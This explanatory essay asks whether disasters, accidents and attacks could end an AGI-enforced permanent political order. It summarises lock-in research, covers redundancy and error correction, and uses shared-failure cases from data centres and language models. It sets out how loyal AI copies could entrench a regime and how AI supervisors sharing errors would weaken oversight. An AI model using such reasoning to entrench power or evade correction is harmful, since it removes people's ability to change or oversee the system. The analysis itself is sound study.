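# Could disasters break AGI-enabled lock-in? Outside shocks and redundancy

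## What AGI-enabled lock-in is and what counts as an outside shock

AGI-enabled lock-in is a possible future in which people use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can, to keep some important feature of society unchanged for a very long time. The feature might be a form of government, an official religion or a ban on some weapon. A typical example is a world government whose soldiers, police and judges are all AI systems loyal to one constitution. The question is whether that constitution would survive an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or one of the government's own experiments going badly wrong.

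The philosopher William MacAskill describes how such a government might come about in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power (a country, a company, an alliance or a global government) trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The AGI then either runs the country itself or advises military and police robots that obey the constitution. To protect against disasters, the dominant power stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in several places. It also reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the systems doing the daily work still have their original goals.

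MacAskill takes the argument from a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which he calls the best discussion of lock-in he knows of. Forethought's web edition, *AGI and Lock-in*, followed in 2023.

### Three claims about what is possible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, make three claims, all on the condition that AGI exists.

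- People could preserve very detailed descriptions of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently and faithfully, until something external stopped them or the goals themselves told them to stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

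The claim about faithful pursuit makes an exception for external causes, such as disasters, so the claim about millions of years has to address them. The paper says that its arguments about disasters and about preserving information both "seem solid", but it expresses less confidence that AI systems would stay loyal.

The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. According to a footnote, all cognitive tasks and all economically relevant robotic tasks would be enough. The robotic tasks matter a good deal after a disaster, when someone has to clear rubble and restart power stations. The argument does not need superintelligence, which the paper mostly sets aside.

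The claim about millions of years also rests on the strong assumption that the institution starts out with no serious rival. Finnveden and colleagues call this a "dominant institution". It has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as it can. They think it could probably stay in power, apart from a few limits such as meeting an alien civilisation or eventually running out of usable resources. MacAskill also considers looser cases, in which a single country locks in its own order or two countries bind themselves by a treaty that AGI enforces. Neither would have the same protection, since a neighbour could take advantage of a severe earthquake.

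The argument so far is that somebody could build such an institution. The paper only briefly discusses whether anybody will, and it allows that almost no one may want an order that its own makers could not later change.

They do give one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then over a long enough time it will enter one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an open world has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of locking in. After 5,000 years, the chance that it has done so is above 99%. But it may not stay locked in if disasters can break locked-in orders and return the world to its open state. If the yearly chance of locking in is p and the yearly chance of a break (the hazard rate) is q, the world spends a share p/(p+q) of the long run locked in. With p still at 1 in 1,000, that share is 99.9% if q is one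 in a million, but only half if q is also 1 in 1,000.

### What "locked in" means

People often call something locked in when nobody can change it, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses the term similarly, for a future whose key aspects are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition leaves open who must be unable to make the change. For example, an AI system built to dislike a certain reform may be able to carry it out but will never do so.

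Their own test compares uncertainty before and after the lock-in about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The uncertainty must be notable beforehand and much smaller afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping more than a trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Such an observer would still treat effectively unpredictable processes, such as the weather, as random.

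Eruptions and accidents presumably count as the same kind of factor as the weather. If so, the test for lock-in already includes the risk of disaster. If some eruption would probably bring down an order within 100,000 years and leave the future open again, that order is not locked in for millions of years, even if it rules firmly until then.

Management researchers have used the word differently. *Path Dependence or Path Creation?* (Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe, 2010) quotes a definition by Vergne and Durand on which lock-in occurs "if no exogenous shock disturbs the system", meaning a shock from outside. On this definition, an order counts as locked in until an outside shock, such as an asteroid impact, disturbs it, so disasters can break lock-in by definition. Under the 2022 test, whether they can is a factual question that depends on how often such disasters happen and what they would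 do to this particular kind of institution.

MacAskill points out that the test is vague because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no precise thresholds, so no sharp boundary separates lock-in from weaker forms of influence over the future. Finnveden and colleagues care most about "global value lock-in", in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to leave it. They find the term useful even for a lock-in that ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is.

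### Why copies differ from officials

Human regimes lose their founding purpose partly because their founders die. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) called succession "the key to longevity" for a totalitarian state. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. A dominant institution run by AGI would combine both dangers.

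It is unclear how much ageing matters. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also report Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg's figure is right, most dictators lose power fairly soon for reasons other than old age, so an immortal leader alone would not make a regime last.

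Besides preventing death, copying would help guard against coups, which need soldiers or police to change sides or stand back. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more generally that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

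They also note that religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries in part because people can copy the key texts unchanged. But each generation has to interpret the texts afresh, including on questions their writers never thought of. A stored AGI could answer such questions itself. MacAskill compares reloading the original system to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

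Suppose an earthquake destroys a capital city. A human government would lose ministers, judges and generals, and would have to replace them with people who have their own opinions. An AI government would load stored copies of its systems onto computers elsewhere. It would lose whatever the destroyed systems had learned since they were last copied, but it would keep its goals. Redundancy here means keeping more copies of data, AI systems and equipment than the institution needs, so that losing some of them does no lasting harm. The equipment is as necessary as the data, because a stored AI system can't run without a computer and electricity.

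None of this guarantees that the running systems keep the goals they began with. An AGI has to learn new facts and adjust its habits of thought, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, experience may slowly change them. This unintended change is called value drift. Finnveden and colleagues propose to control it by resetting systems to a tested state, having other systems supervise them and taking majority votes among many copies, but they admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. Drift is a different threat from an asteroid, though, and the question about disasters is clearest if we assume the institution has solved the drift problem.

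### Four kinds of shock

An outside shock is a disruptive event that does not begin with a change in the institution's own goals. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) draws the line differently, dividing threats to humanity into exogenous ones, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, and endogenous ones, which human activity causes or contributes to. Under that scheme, a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth would be endogenous. For a question about lock-in, it makes more sense to count the experiment as an outside shock, because the institution's goals would not have changed beforehand. Garud and colleagues argue that the line between inside and outside always depends on where the people involved draw their boundaries. Four kinds of shock count as outside when the line is drawn at goals.

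Local disasters include earthquakes, floods and fires, which may destroy a data centre or a whole region but leave the rest of the world intact. Global natural disasters, such as a very large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption, affect every continent at once.

Accidents that the institution causes itself are more varied. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts risks by their origin and separates several kinds of unintended harm. These include accidents that people foresaw as possible, such as an engineered germ escaping from a laboratory, and harms that nobody foresaw, most plausibly from a new technology. They also include damage from a widespread activity that stays hidden for a long time, as the harm from asbestos did. A dominant institution could suffer any of these. It might be more exposed to the slow, hidden kind, since a government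 without rivals has no foreign critics to point out its mistakes.

The remaining kind of outside shock is hostile action, which includes sabotage, hacking, rebellion, and attack by aliens. If the institution's own AI systems attack it because their goals have changed, the cause is value drift, so the attack doesn't count as an outside shock.

The 2022 paper covers these unevenly. It proposes redundancy against local disasters, and it has one section on natural disasters and another on actors who do not share the institution's goals. It says much less about self-inflicted accidents, which get no section of their own. This is a gap, because an institution that spans the world can also make a mistake everywhere at once. Finnveden and colleagues discuss one example, a software fault that copies itself from system to system like a virus, and think that a careful institution could make it very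 improbable.

### Three results

Whatever the cause, a shock severe enough to stop the institution from governing can end in three ways.

One possible result of an outside shock is permanent destruction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that a catastrophe causes human extinction only if it kills everybody or prevents the survivors from recovering in the long term. Similarly, a shock permanently destroys a machine institution only if it destroys every usable copy or leaves the surviving copies without the power, tools and materials to rebuild.

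Another is interruption, in which the courts close and the police robots stop, perhaps for a century, until surviving copies restore the same constitution. People who lived in the gap would remember it as freedom or chaos, but the lock-in would have held because the long-run outcome would be the one the well-informed observer had expected.

The last is weakening, in which the institution survives but somebody else becomes strong enough to take over. This depends on relative strength. An institution that lost nine-tenths of its machines would still dominate if everyone else had lost as much, but a smaller loss could end its dominance if it fell on the institution alone. A long interruption may also turn into a weakening, because it gives other groups time to arm and organise before the institution has rebuilt.

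Only destruction and weakening end the lock-in, and neither is sure to make other futures possible again. The new rulers may hold much the same values as the old ones, so the value lock-in would continue even though the institution had fallen. If the disaster wipes out humanity along with the machines, the result is another lock-in, since Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in event.

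### Why the answer matters in both directions

A locked-in order could be a tyranny, and an asteroid that ended it might then be a kind of rescue. Some past rulers wanted permanence. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to erase the names of gods other than Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but the old worship gradually returned after his death. Nazi Germany, the "Thousand-Year Reich", lasted twelve years. Either might have lasted much longer with loyal enforcers that could be copied. But locked-in values can also do great harm without being cruel. They may leave out something worth having and be too rigid for anyone to correct the omission.

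But the same copies would protect a good order equally well. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights, liberal democracy and a ban on weapons of mass destruction as things people might want to secure for a very long time. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later. Anyone who relied on a weapons ban would hope that the institution enforcing it could survive an eruption.

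The authors tentatively favour an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Disasters are a problem for this design because one that killed most of the voters but spared the machines would leave the constitution in force with hardly anyone left to amend it.

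## The case that redundancy would outlast disasters, and the case for doubt

### From flipped bits to worldwide catastrophes

The argument that a locked-in order would survive disasters starts with very small faults and works up to worldwide ones. A stored AI system is a long string of bits, and a failing chip will occasionally flip one. Digital error correction stores extra data so that a computer can find and restore flipped bits. The simplest method keeps several copies and sets each bit to the value that most of them share. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the chance of random damage changing the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

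Error-correcting codes only work if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all its bits at once, and no encoding inside that computer can bring them back. So the institution also keeps complete copies in distant places. Events that cause many errors together are rare and easy to notice, because somebody sees the earthquake or the machine stops working. The institution then makes a fresh copy from a surviving one. It would lose everything only if every site were destroyed within the time it takes to replace one.

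Finnveden and colleagues extend this from data to everything the institution needs to recover, including its AI systems and physical resources. They spend only a couple of sentences on this step, although much depends on it. Duplicating a chip factory is far harder than copying a file, and they assume the institution is rich enough to do both. If they are right, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent opponent could end the institution.

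An opponent would have to destroy copies all over the world, and the institution could watch for anyone building weapons on that scale. Any civilisation that wants to survive has to guard against such weapons anyway, so the paper doesn't treat this as a special drawback of lock-in. Its main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, since a hack might cause worldwide trouble in a highly centralised world but not in a decentralised one.

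The paper cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural catastrophe will destroy humanity this century or cause a collapse with no recovery. The main candidates are asteroid and comet impacts, very large eruptions and natural pandemics. Machines don't catch diseases, and according to the paper, a prepared institution could survive the darkened skies that follow an impact or eruption.

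Ord's figure works out at roughly one in a million per year, and at that constant rate humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An institution would need a rate of about one in ten million per year to have a 90% chance. The rarity of natural catastrophes is therefore not enough, and the machines must also be about ten times harder to wipe out than people are. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to be "much more robust" than humans are today, and the claim about millions of years depends on that robustness.

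### How sure the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about loyalty than about disasters, but even on loyalty they know of no credible objection to total stability. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so while stagnating completely. Without growth or new technology, its AI systems would rarely face situations that tested their goals. But they acknowledge that an institution that stops developing too early may lack the technology to survive later dangers. It would need defences against asteroids and long winters in place before it stopped.

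Over billions or trillions of years, a society would face further problems, including alien civilisations, the need to leave Earth, and physical events that nobody can yet predict. The authors note that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They also give a more cautious probability of at least 20% that such stability is feasible. Both estimates are judgements rather than calculations.

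### Foresight and escape velocity

MacAskill argues that foresight would also protect against disasters. He accepts that disease, floods and droughts have often upended the existing order, but he expects advanced AI to model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead, so that "almost any environmental risks could be predicted and managed". He makes this argument in one sentence and gives no estimate. His examples are mostly regional disasters, which redundancy would handle even without a forecast. Foresight would be most valuable against rare global disasters, where a warning could give the institution time to move equipment or deflect an asteroid.

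MacAskill's more original contribution is to explain how an order could become so durable. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. During those years they find ways to make it very likely that they will stay for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues had made a similar point, that an institution can begin with enough stability for a few decades and make itself more stable over time.

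Whether this leads to permanence depends on how fast the risk shrinks. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first 10 years. If it faces the same 10% in every later round, its chance of lasting 17 rounds, or about 1.3 million years, is only 17%. If the chance of falling halves each round, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. Permanence therefore requires the risk per round to keep shrinking even though the rounds keep getting longer.

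A government might manage that with coups by replacing its soldiers with loyal machines. It can't make volcanoes erupt less often, so it would have to keep reducing the damage from eruptions. It seems most vulnerable in the early decades, when it has few copies and untested backups. But that period is short, and Ord's figure implies that a natural catastrophe big enough to destroy humanity is very unlikely to happen during it.

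### Events that erase a difference

No published critic seems to argue that natural disasters in particular would break this kind of lock-in. The doubts come from work on related questions and need some adapting to apply here.

The most precise version comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future, and Tarsney asks whether those effects would last. He imagines somebody trying to put the world into a better state, such as having a surviving civilisation 1,000 years from now, and hoping it stays there. An "exogenous nullifying event" is anything that later erases the difference between success and failure. A negative event destroys the good state, while a positive one brings it about even though the original effort failed, as when a new intelligent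 species evolves after humans have died out.

"Exogenous" here means only that the event comes from outside the model. A civilisation's own self-destructive war counts, and so does what Tarsney calls a lethal "meme", so his category is wider than that of outside shocks. He assumes that nullifying events arrive at a constant average rate, r per year. The chance that none has happened by year t is then e^(−rt). If the good state is worth v per year, and the effort raises its probability by p, the expected value of the effort is

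p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

with the integral running from the start of the far future until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Unless r is tiny, the integral is close to 1/r. At one event per 10,000 years, on average, an effort gets credit for about 10,000 years of benefit, however long the planet lasts.

Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing extinction risk. If civilisation stays on Earth, reducing extinction risk does more good only if r is below about 0.000000012 per year, or one event in 83 million years. If civilisation spreads through space and keeps growing, r need only be below 0.000135 per year, or one event in about 7,400 years.

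These thresholds depend on deliberately pessimistic guesses about what $1 million can achieve, so they should not be read as estimates of how long anything lasts. With more generous guesses, the Earth-only threshold rises to about 0.006. Tarsney does not estimate r itself. He is reasonably confident that it is below 0.01, but sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as 10⁻²⁰.

Only the e^(−rt) part carries over to lock-in, where r becomes the hazard rate of events that would end the locked-in order.

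| Events per year (r) | Average wait | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 37% | practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 99.99% | 99% |

An institution could therefore look extremely stable for as long as recorded history and still have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Ordinary experience could not distinguish the second row from the fourth.

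Uncertainty about r somewhat raises the institution's chance of survival. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 18%, because there is an even chance that the rate is the low one. Plugging the average of the two rates into the formula would wrongly give almost no chance. Tarsney notes that long survival is also evidence that the rate was low all along.

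He largely agrees with the 2022 argument about natural disasters, at least for a civilisation that has spread to other stars, which he expects to be immune to nearly all of them. He worries instead about dangers that people create. The existential risks that most concern us today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may bring others just as unexpected, and a defence built from a list of known threats could miss them. A stagnant institution would avoid most of these new risks, but it would keep any hidden faults in its existing technology.

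Tarsney also suspects that changes to institutions and values don't last as long as the effects of preventing extinction, since people can undo them later or make the same changes anyway. His reasoning fits institutions that people run and can reform. The 2022 paper describes a locked-in institution whose enforcers don't want reform and can stop others from attempting it. Tarsney's model can represent such an institution with a very low r, but whether anyone could build one is disputed.

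### Immortal things that change anyway

The economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) replies to MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, which also connects the immortality of AI with lasting values. Hanson objects that immortality is "far from sufficient" for stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots", meaning that it gradually works less well as people patch it or as the systems around it change.

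Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values separate from the parts of it that change through learning. He concludes that MacAskill's argument requires a power that has somehow kept its values stable and then takes over the world. He thinks only one scenario comes close, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, and he finds it unlikely.

His examples are weaker than they first appear. Firms and nations are made of people, who die and get replaced, and software changes largely because people change it. An institution that reloads a tested original would do something no firm or city can. Finnveden and colleagues also add safeguards against drift rather than relying on immortality alone.

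But rot matters more after a disaster than before one. In quiet times an institution can keep its machines, software and surroundings matched to one another. After a global catastrophe, a restored AI might have to run on improvised hardware in conditions its tests never covered. It would have to learn quickly, with fewer supervisors to catch any value drift. So an order could survive the disaster physically and lose its original goals during the repairs. Nobody has estimated how likely that is, but the possibility means that the authors' confidence about disasters can't be entirely separate from their lower confidence about loyalty.

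### Eruptions and the fall of dynasties

A simpler reason for doubt is that natural shocks have helped bring down governments before. *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes of Chinese dynastic collapse* (Gao, Ludlow and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 68 dynasties that fell between 1 and 1911 CE. It compared the most commonly cited date of each collapse with the dates of 156 eruptions that left sulfate in polar ice.

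Of the 68 collapses, 62 had at least one eruption between ten years before and two years after. The raw count exaggerates the link, because eruptions were common enough that about 44 collapses would have had one in that window by chance. To allow for this, the researchers randomly moved the collapse dates 10,000 times and counted the eruptions near each new set of dates. The real dates had more eruptions near them than chance would explain (p = 0.0005), and the effect seemed confined to the decade before a collapse.

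An eruption was usually not enough on its own to bring down a dynasty. Gao and colleagues also had yearly records of warfare for the 25 collapses after 849. Dynasties that fell after weak volcanic shocks had mostly already been through heavy fighting, while those that fell after strong shocks had seen less of it. No dynasty fell soon after the huge eruptions of Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 or Tambora in 1815. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 with no eruption beforehand, after more warfare than preceded any of the other 24 collapses.

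Little of this transfers directly to machines. Eruptions hurt Chinese dynasties mainly by bringing cold and drought in the growing season, which ruined harvests and left the state short of tax revenue and grain. Rebels, ambitious generals and neighbouring powers could then take advantage, using the doctrine of the "mandate of heaven" to present bad weather as a sign that the rulers had lost divine approval. A dominant institution run by AI would not need harvests to survive and would have no disloyal generals.

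The finding that a moderate shock can bring down a government already under strain does apply to AGI-enabled institutions. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, ageing, new technology and rebellion as past sources of instability, but not natural disasters. They say the list isn't exhaustive, and the Chinese record suggests that disasters often destabilise governments through the causes already on it. An institution that had removed those causes would also have removed much of the danger from eruptions, but one that had only partly removed them might still fall during a bad decade.

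The dynasties also show how a regime can fall while its values survive. Gao and colleagues found that warfare usually dropped soon after a collapse, and they suggest that the mandate of heaven made a new dynasty easier to accept. The idea dated from the Zhou dynasty, which ended in 256 BCE, and it outlasted one dynasty after another. So repeated changes of ruler don't by themselves show that a lock-in has failed.

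In reply to arguments from history, MacAskill says that past flux does not entail future flux. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles. He thinks past change happened mainly because people die, can't determine their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably represent them after death, and that technology could remove all of these limits. This reply works well against an argument that simply counts fallen empires, but less well for disasters. A roulette wheel settles because it runs out of energy, whereas asteroid impacts and eruptions will not stop on any timescale that matters here, so stability would have to come from the institution's ability to withstand them.

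### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement about disasters is over two questions of fact. The first is whether the copies fail independently. If they share a design, a software update or a supplier, a single fault could disable all of them (a common-cause failure), and adding more copies of the same kind would not help. The second is how often there would be a global event capable of defeating the whole institution, including its ability to rebuild and stay ahead of rivals. Together the answers largely determine the hazard rate from outside shocks, which must be below about one in ten million per year for a lock-in to last millions of years.

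## Whether all the copies could fail together

A small example shows how quickly majority voting improves as copies are added. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a bit, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. With five copies the figure is 0.9%, and with seven it is 0.3%. Every extra pair of copies means that one more copy has to go wrong at the same time, which multiplies the risk by another small factor. That is why the error rate falls exponentially. (It only works if each copy is right more than half the time. Otherwise extra copies make the vote worse.)

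Voting can protect calculations as well as stored data. The Forethought paper describes splitting a computation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common output. A computation of w steps then takes about w log(w) steps, which is manageable even when w is enormous.

As before, all of this assumes that errors are independent, which is fair only for small hardware faults.

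### A petabyte for a billion years

When Forethought's paper was shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage the scheme would need to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of any error. Finnveden worked out an answer in December 2022.

He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which he thinks better hardware could greatly reduce. The computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. An error becomes permanent only if most copies of the same bit flip on the same day.

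| Copies of each bit | Chance per day that the majority flips | After a billion years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of being intact |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | About two million wrong bits in the petabyte |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

Finnveden estimates a million errors with three copies, but his own inputs give closer to two million. The difference hardly matters, because each extra pair of copies divides the daily risk by about 20 billion.

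The daily reset also matters. With a monthly reset, the chance of keeping the whole petabyte intact on five copies drops to about 91%, and a yearly reset would leave about 13 wrong bits on average. Voting also can't restore data from a disk that has lost its magnetism, so Finnveden assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces hardware before it fails.

He then allows for accidents that destroy a whole site. Each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, and the institution replaces a lost copy within a day. All five fail on the same day with probability 10⁻¹⁵, so the chance of avoiding this for a billion years is 99.96%. Storing five copies of each bit at each site takes 25 petabytes in total. On the same assumptions, with a sixth site the chance would be 99.96% over a trillion years.

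### What the redundancy costs

Trammell pointed out that 24 of every 25 bits of storage would then be spare copies. A civilisation that used its storage this way might lose out to rivals that didn't. Even one with no rivals might accept some risk of value drift later in exchange for ten times as much usable storage now.

Finnveden agreed that storing everything this way would be a serious handicap. But the institution would need such care only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, and that would take few resources. He also suggested that random errors might act like cancer, splitting a civilisation into rival factions that a united enemy could conquer. If so, even a civilisation that didn't care about value drift would want to prevent these errors. A very rich institution would have the resources to protect its files anyway, though it might not bother if it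 cared much more about the present than the future.

This is a good answer for files, but not for the power stations and chip factories needed to run them.

### One cause, every copy

Suppose that some kind of event can destroy all the copies at once, and that it strikes at a constant hazard rate of λ per year. By the same formula as in Tarsney's model, the chance of surviving T years is at most exp(−λT), however many copies there are. Finnveden and Trammell don't do this calculation. An event that came once in a million years on average would leave almost no chance of surviving a billion years. For a 99% chance of surviving that long, λ would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹¹ per year, a thousand times lower than the 10⁻⁸ needed for a million years.

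Even very rare shared failures would undermine this result. Finnveden's example has five sites, each with a 0.1% daily risk of failure. If one in a million of each site's failures came from an event that hit all five, the chance of lasting a million years would fall to 69%, and the chance of lasting a billion would be practically nil. Adding a hundred sites wouldn't help if the same event would destroy them too.

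No track record could confirm that λ is low enough. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 100 million years, an observer would have to watch for about 300 million years without seeing it. The institution would instead have to rely on its understanding of how its systems fail.

λ excludes interruptions, such as a fault that stopped every machine for a week, as long as something could restart the machines. Asteroids and eruptions contribute to λ, and so do shared faults, which can hit every site without any physical disaster. Recent failures of redundant systems give some idea of how this happens.

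### A fire, a drone attack and a bad update

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon. The fire destroyed G-Drive, a storage system used by 125,000 officials. According to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* (2025), it held about 858 terabytes, close to the petabyte in Finnveden's example. The ministry had no backup, and an official explained that G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". Another official believed that the final versions of government reports had survived in a separate system.

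A state audit later found that the problem went well beyond G-Drive. Kim Hae-sol (2026), in *Audit Board: Data Centre Fire Was a Wholly Man-Made Disaster*, reports that 237 of the 709 affected systems kept the original and the backup in the same room. Kim writes that the fire destroyed both copies of all 237, but earlier reports counted only 96 directly damaged systems, so the number lost is unclear. Only 54 of the 709 had a disaster-recovery system, and officials used seven of those in the recovery. None of the 96 systems that burned had a standby server, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

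A careful institution wouldn't keep its backup beside the original, so the fire is weak evidence about copies on different continents. The seven out of 54 is more worrying, because it suggests that counting backups can greatly overstate how many would help in an emergency, although regular drills could reveal the useless ones. Repairs have also been slow. *Interior Minister Inspects Daejeon Data Centre* (Han Jeong-ho, 2026) reports that the government aims to have disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028, three years after the fire. Finnveden's calculation allows one day to replace a lost copy, which is realistic for a file but not for the machines that run it.

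An attack can disable several data centres at once even if they are physically separated. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, divides each of its regions into at least three "isolated and physically separated" zones (Fortune, 2026), so that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The third zone kept running, but some of its services reportedly suffered because they depended on the damaged zones (Insurance Journal, 2026).

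*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attack damaged several sites at once. The zones may well have been nearly independent for accidents, but an attacker can choose to hit them together. This is only weak evidence that a dominant institution's copies would fail together, because the institution would have no hostile neighbour with drones and could spread its copies much more widely. The hidden dependencies are a stronger reason for concern, since a site that survives an attack can still need something from a site that didn't.

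A shared fault can disable computers no matter how far apart they are. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines then needed repair by hand. The fault didn't destroy the data on them, so the failure was temporary.

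A careful institution would install each update on a few machines first and wait. That would have caught CrowdStrike's fault, which crashed computers almost at once, but it wouldn't catch a fault that lies dormant until long after every machine has the update. Many older programs, for example, store the time in a format that runs out on every machine at once in January 2038. The recovery in 2024 also depended on human technicians, whom the fault didn't disable. If a similar fault disabled an AI institution's repair robots along with everything else, the institution might have nobody left to restart them. To avoid this, at least some of the repair robots would have to run on different software.

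### Separate designs with the same mistakes

Different software helps less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs separately, all to the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million test inputs. Each was right more than 99% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than if their failures had been independent.

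Still, no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so a majority vote of all the programs would have been right every time. The experiment shows that engineers can't estimate the chance of programs failing together by simply multiplying their separate failure rates, but it doesn't show that writing separate programs is useless. The students also shared a specification and a similar education, and an institution could vary both.

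Language models seem to have the same problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

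These results bear on the 2022 paper's plan for controlling drift, in which AI systems supervise one another and take majority votes. If a supervisor tends to make the same mistakes as the system it supervises, its approval is weaker evidence that the system is right. But the models in these studies were commercial products, often trained on much the same data, and nobody had tried to make their errors independent. Giving wrong answers on a test is also very different from being disloyal. The studies give a reason to doubt that AI systems' errors are independent, but they don't estimate how often a whole institution would go wrong.

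### An argument that persuades every copy

Copies of a single mind share far more than a training set. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, raised this problem in the comments on the Forethought paper. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure efficiently, is twice as good as the old one. The argument convinces the AI only because of a flaw in how it reasons, and the new design actually produces something other than pleasure.

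If every AI in the civilisation has the same flaw, they will all accept the argument. A majority vote will then confirm the mistake, and error correction will preserve the flaw that caused it. The paper says that error correction can't protect against unpredictable changes that arise when a computer processes data correctly.

Going back to an older copy won't help either, because the older copy reasons in the same way. Wei Dai also considers a civilisation that locks in one design of hedonium, so that no argument for a better design can persuade it to switch. He objects that the original design may already be flawed, and that the AI could still accept some other bad argument about how to produce more of it.

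Finnveden broadly agreed. He said that a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values can't be sure it will reach the right answer, though it could repeat the reasoning under different conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation trying to be correct would succeed. He was more pessimistic about one that felt strongly attached to its current views. An institution built to enforce fixed values is quite likely to have that attachment.

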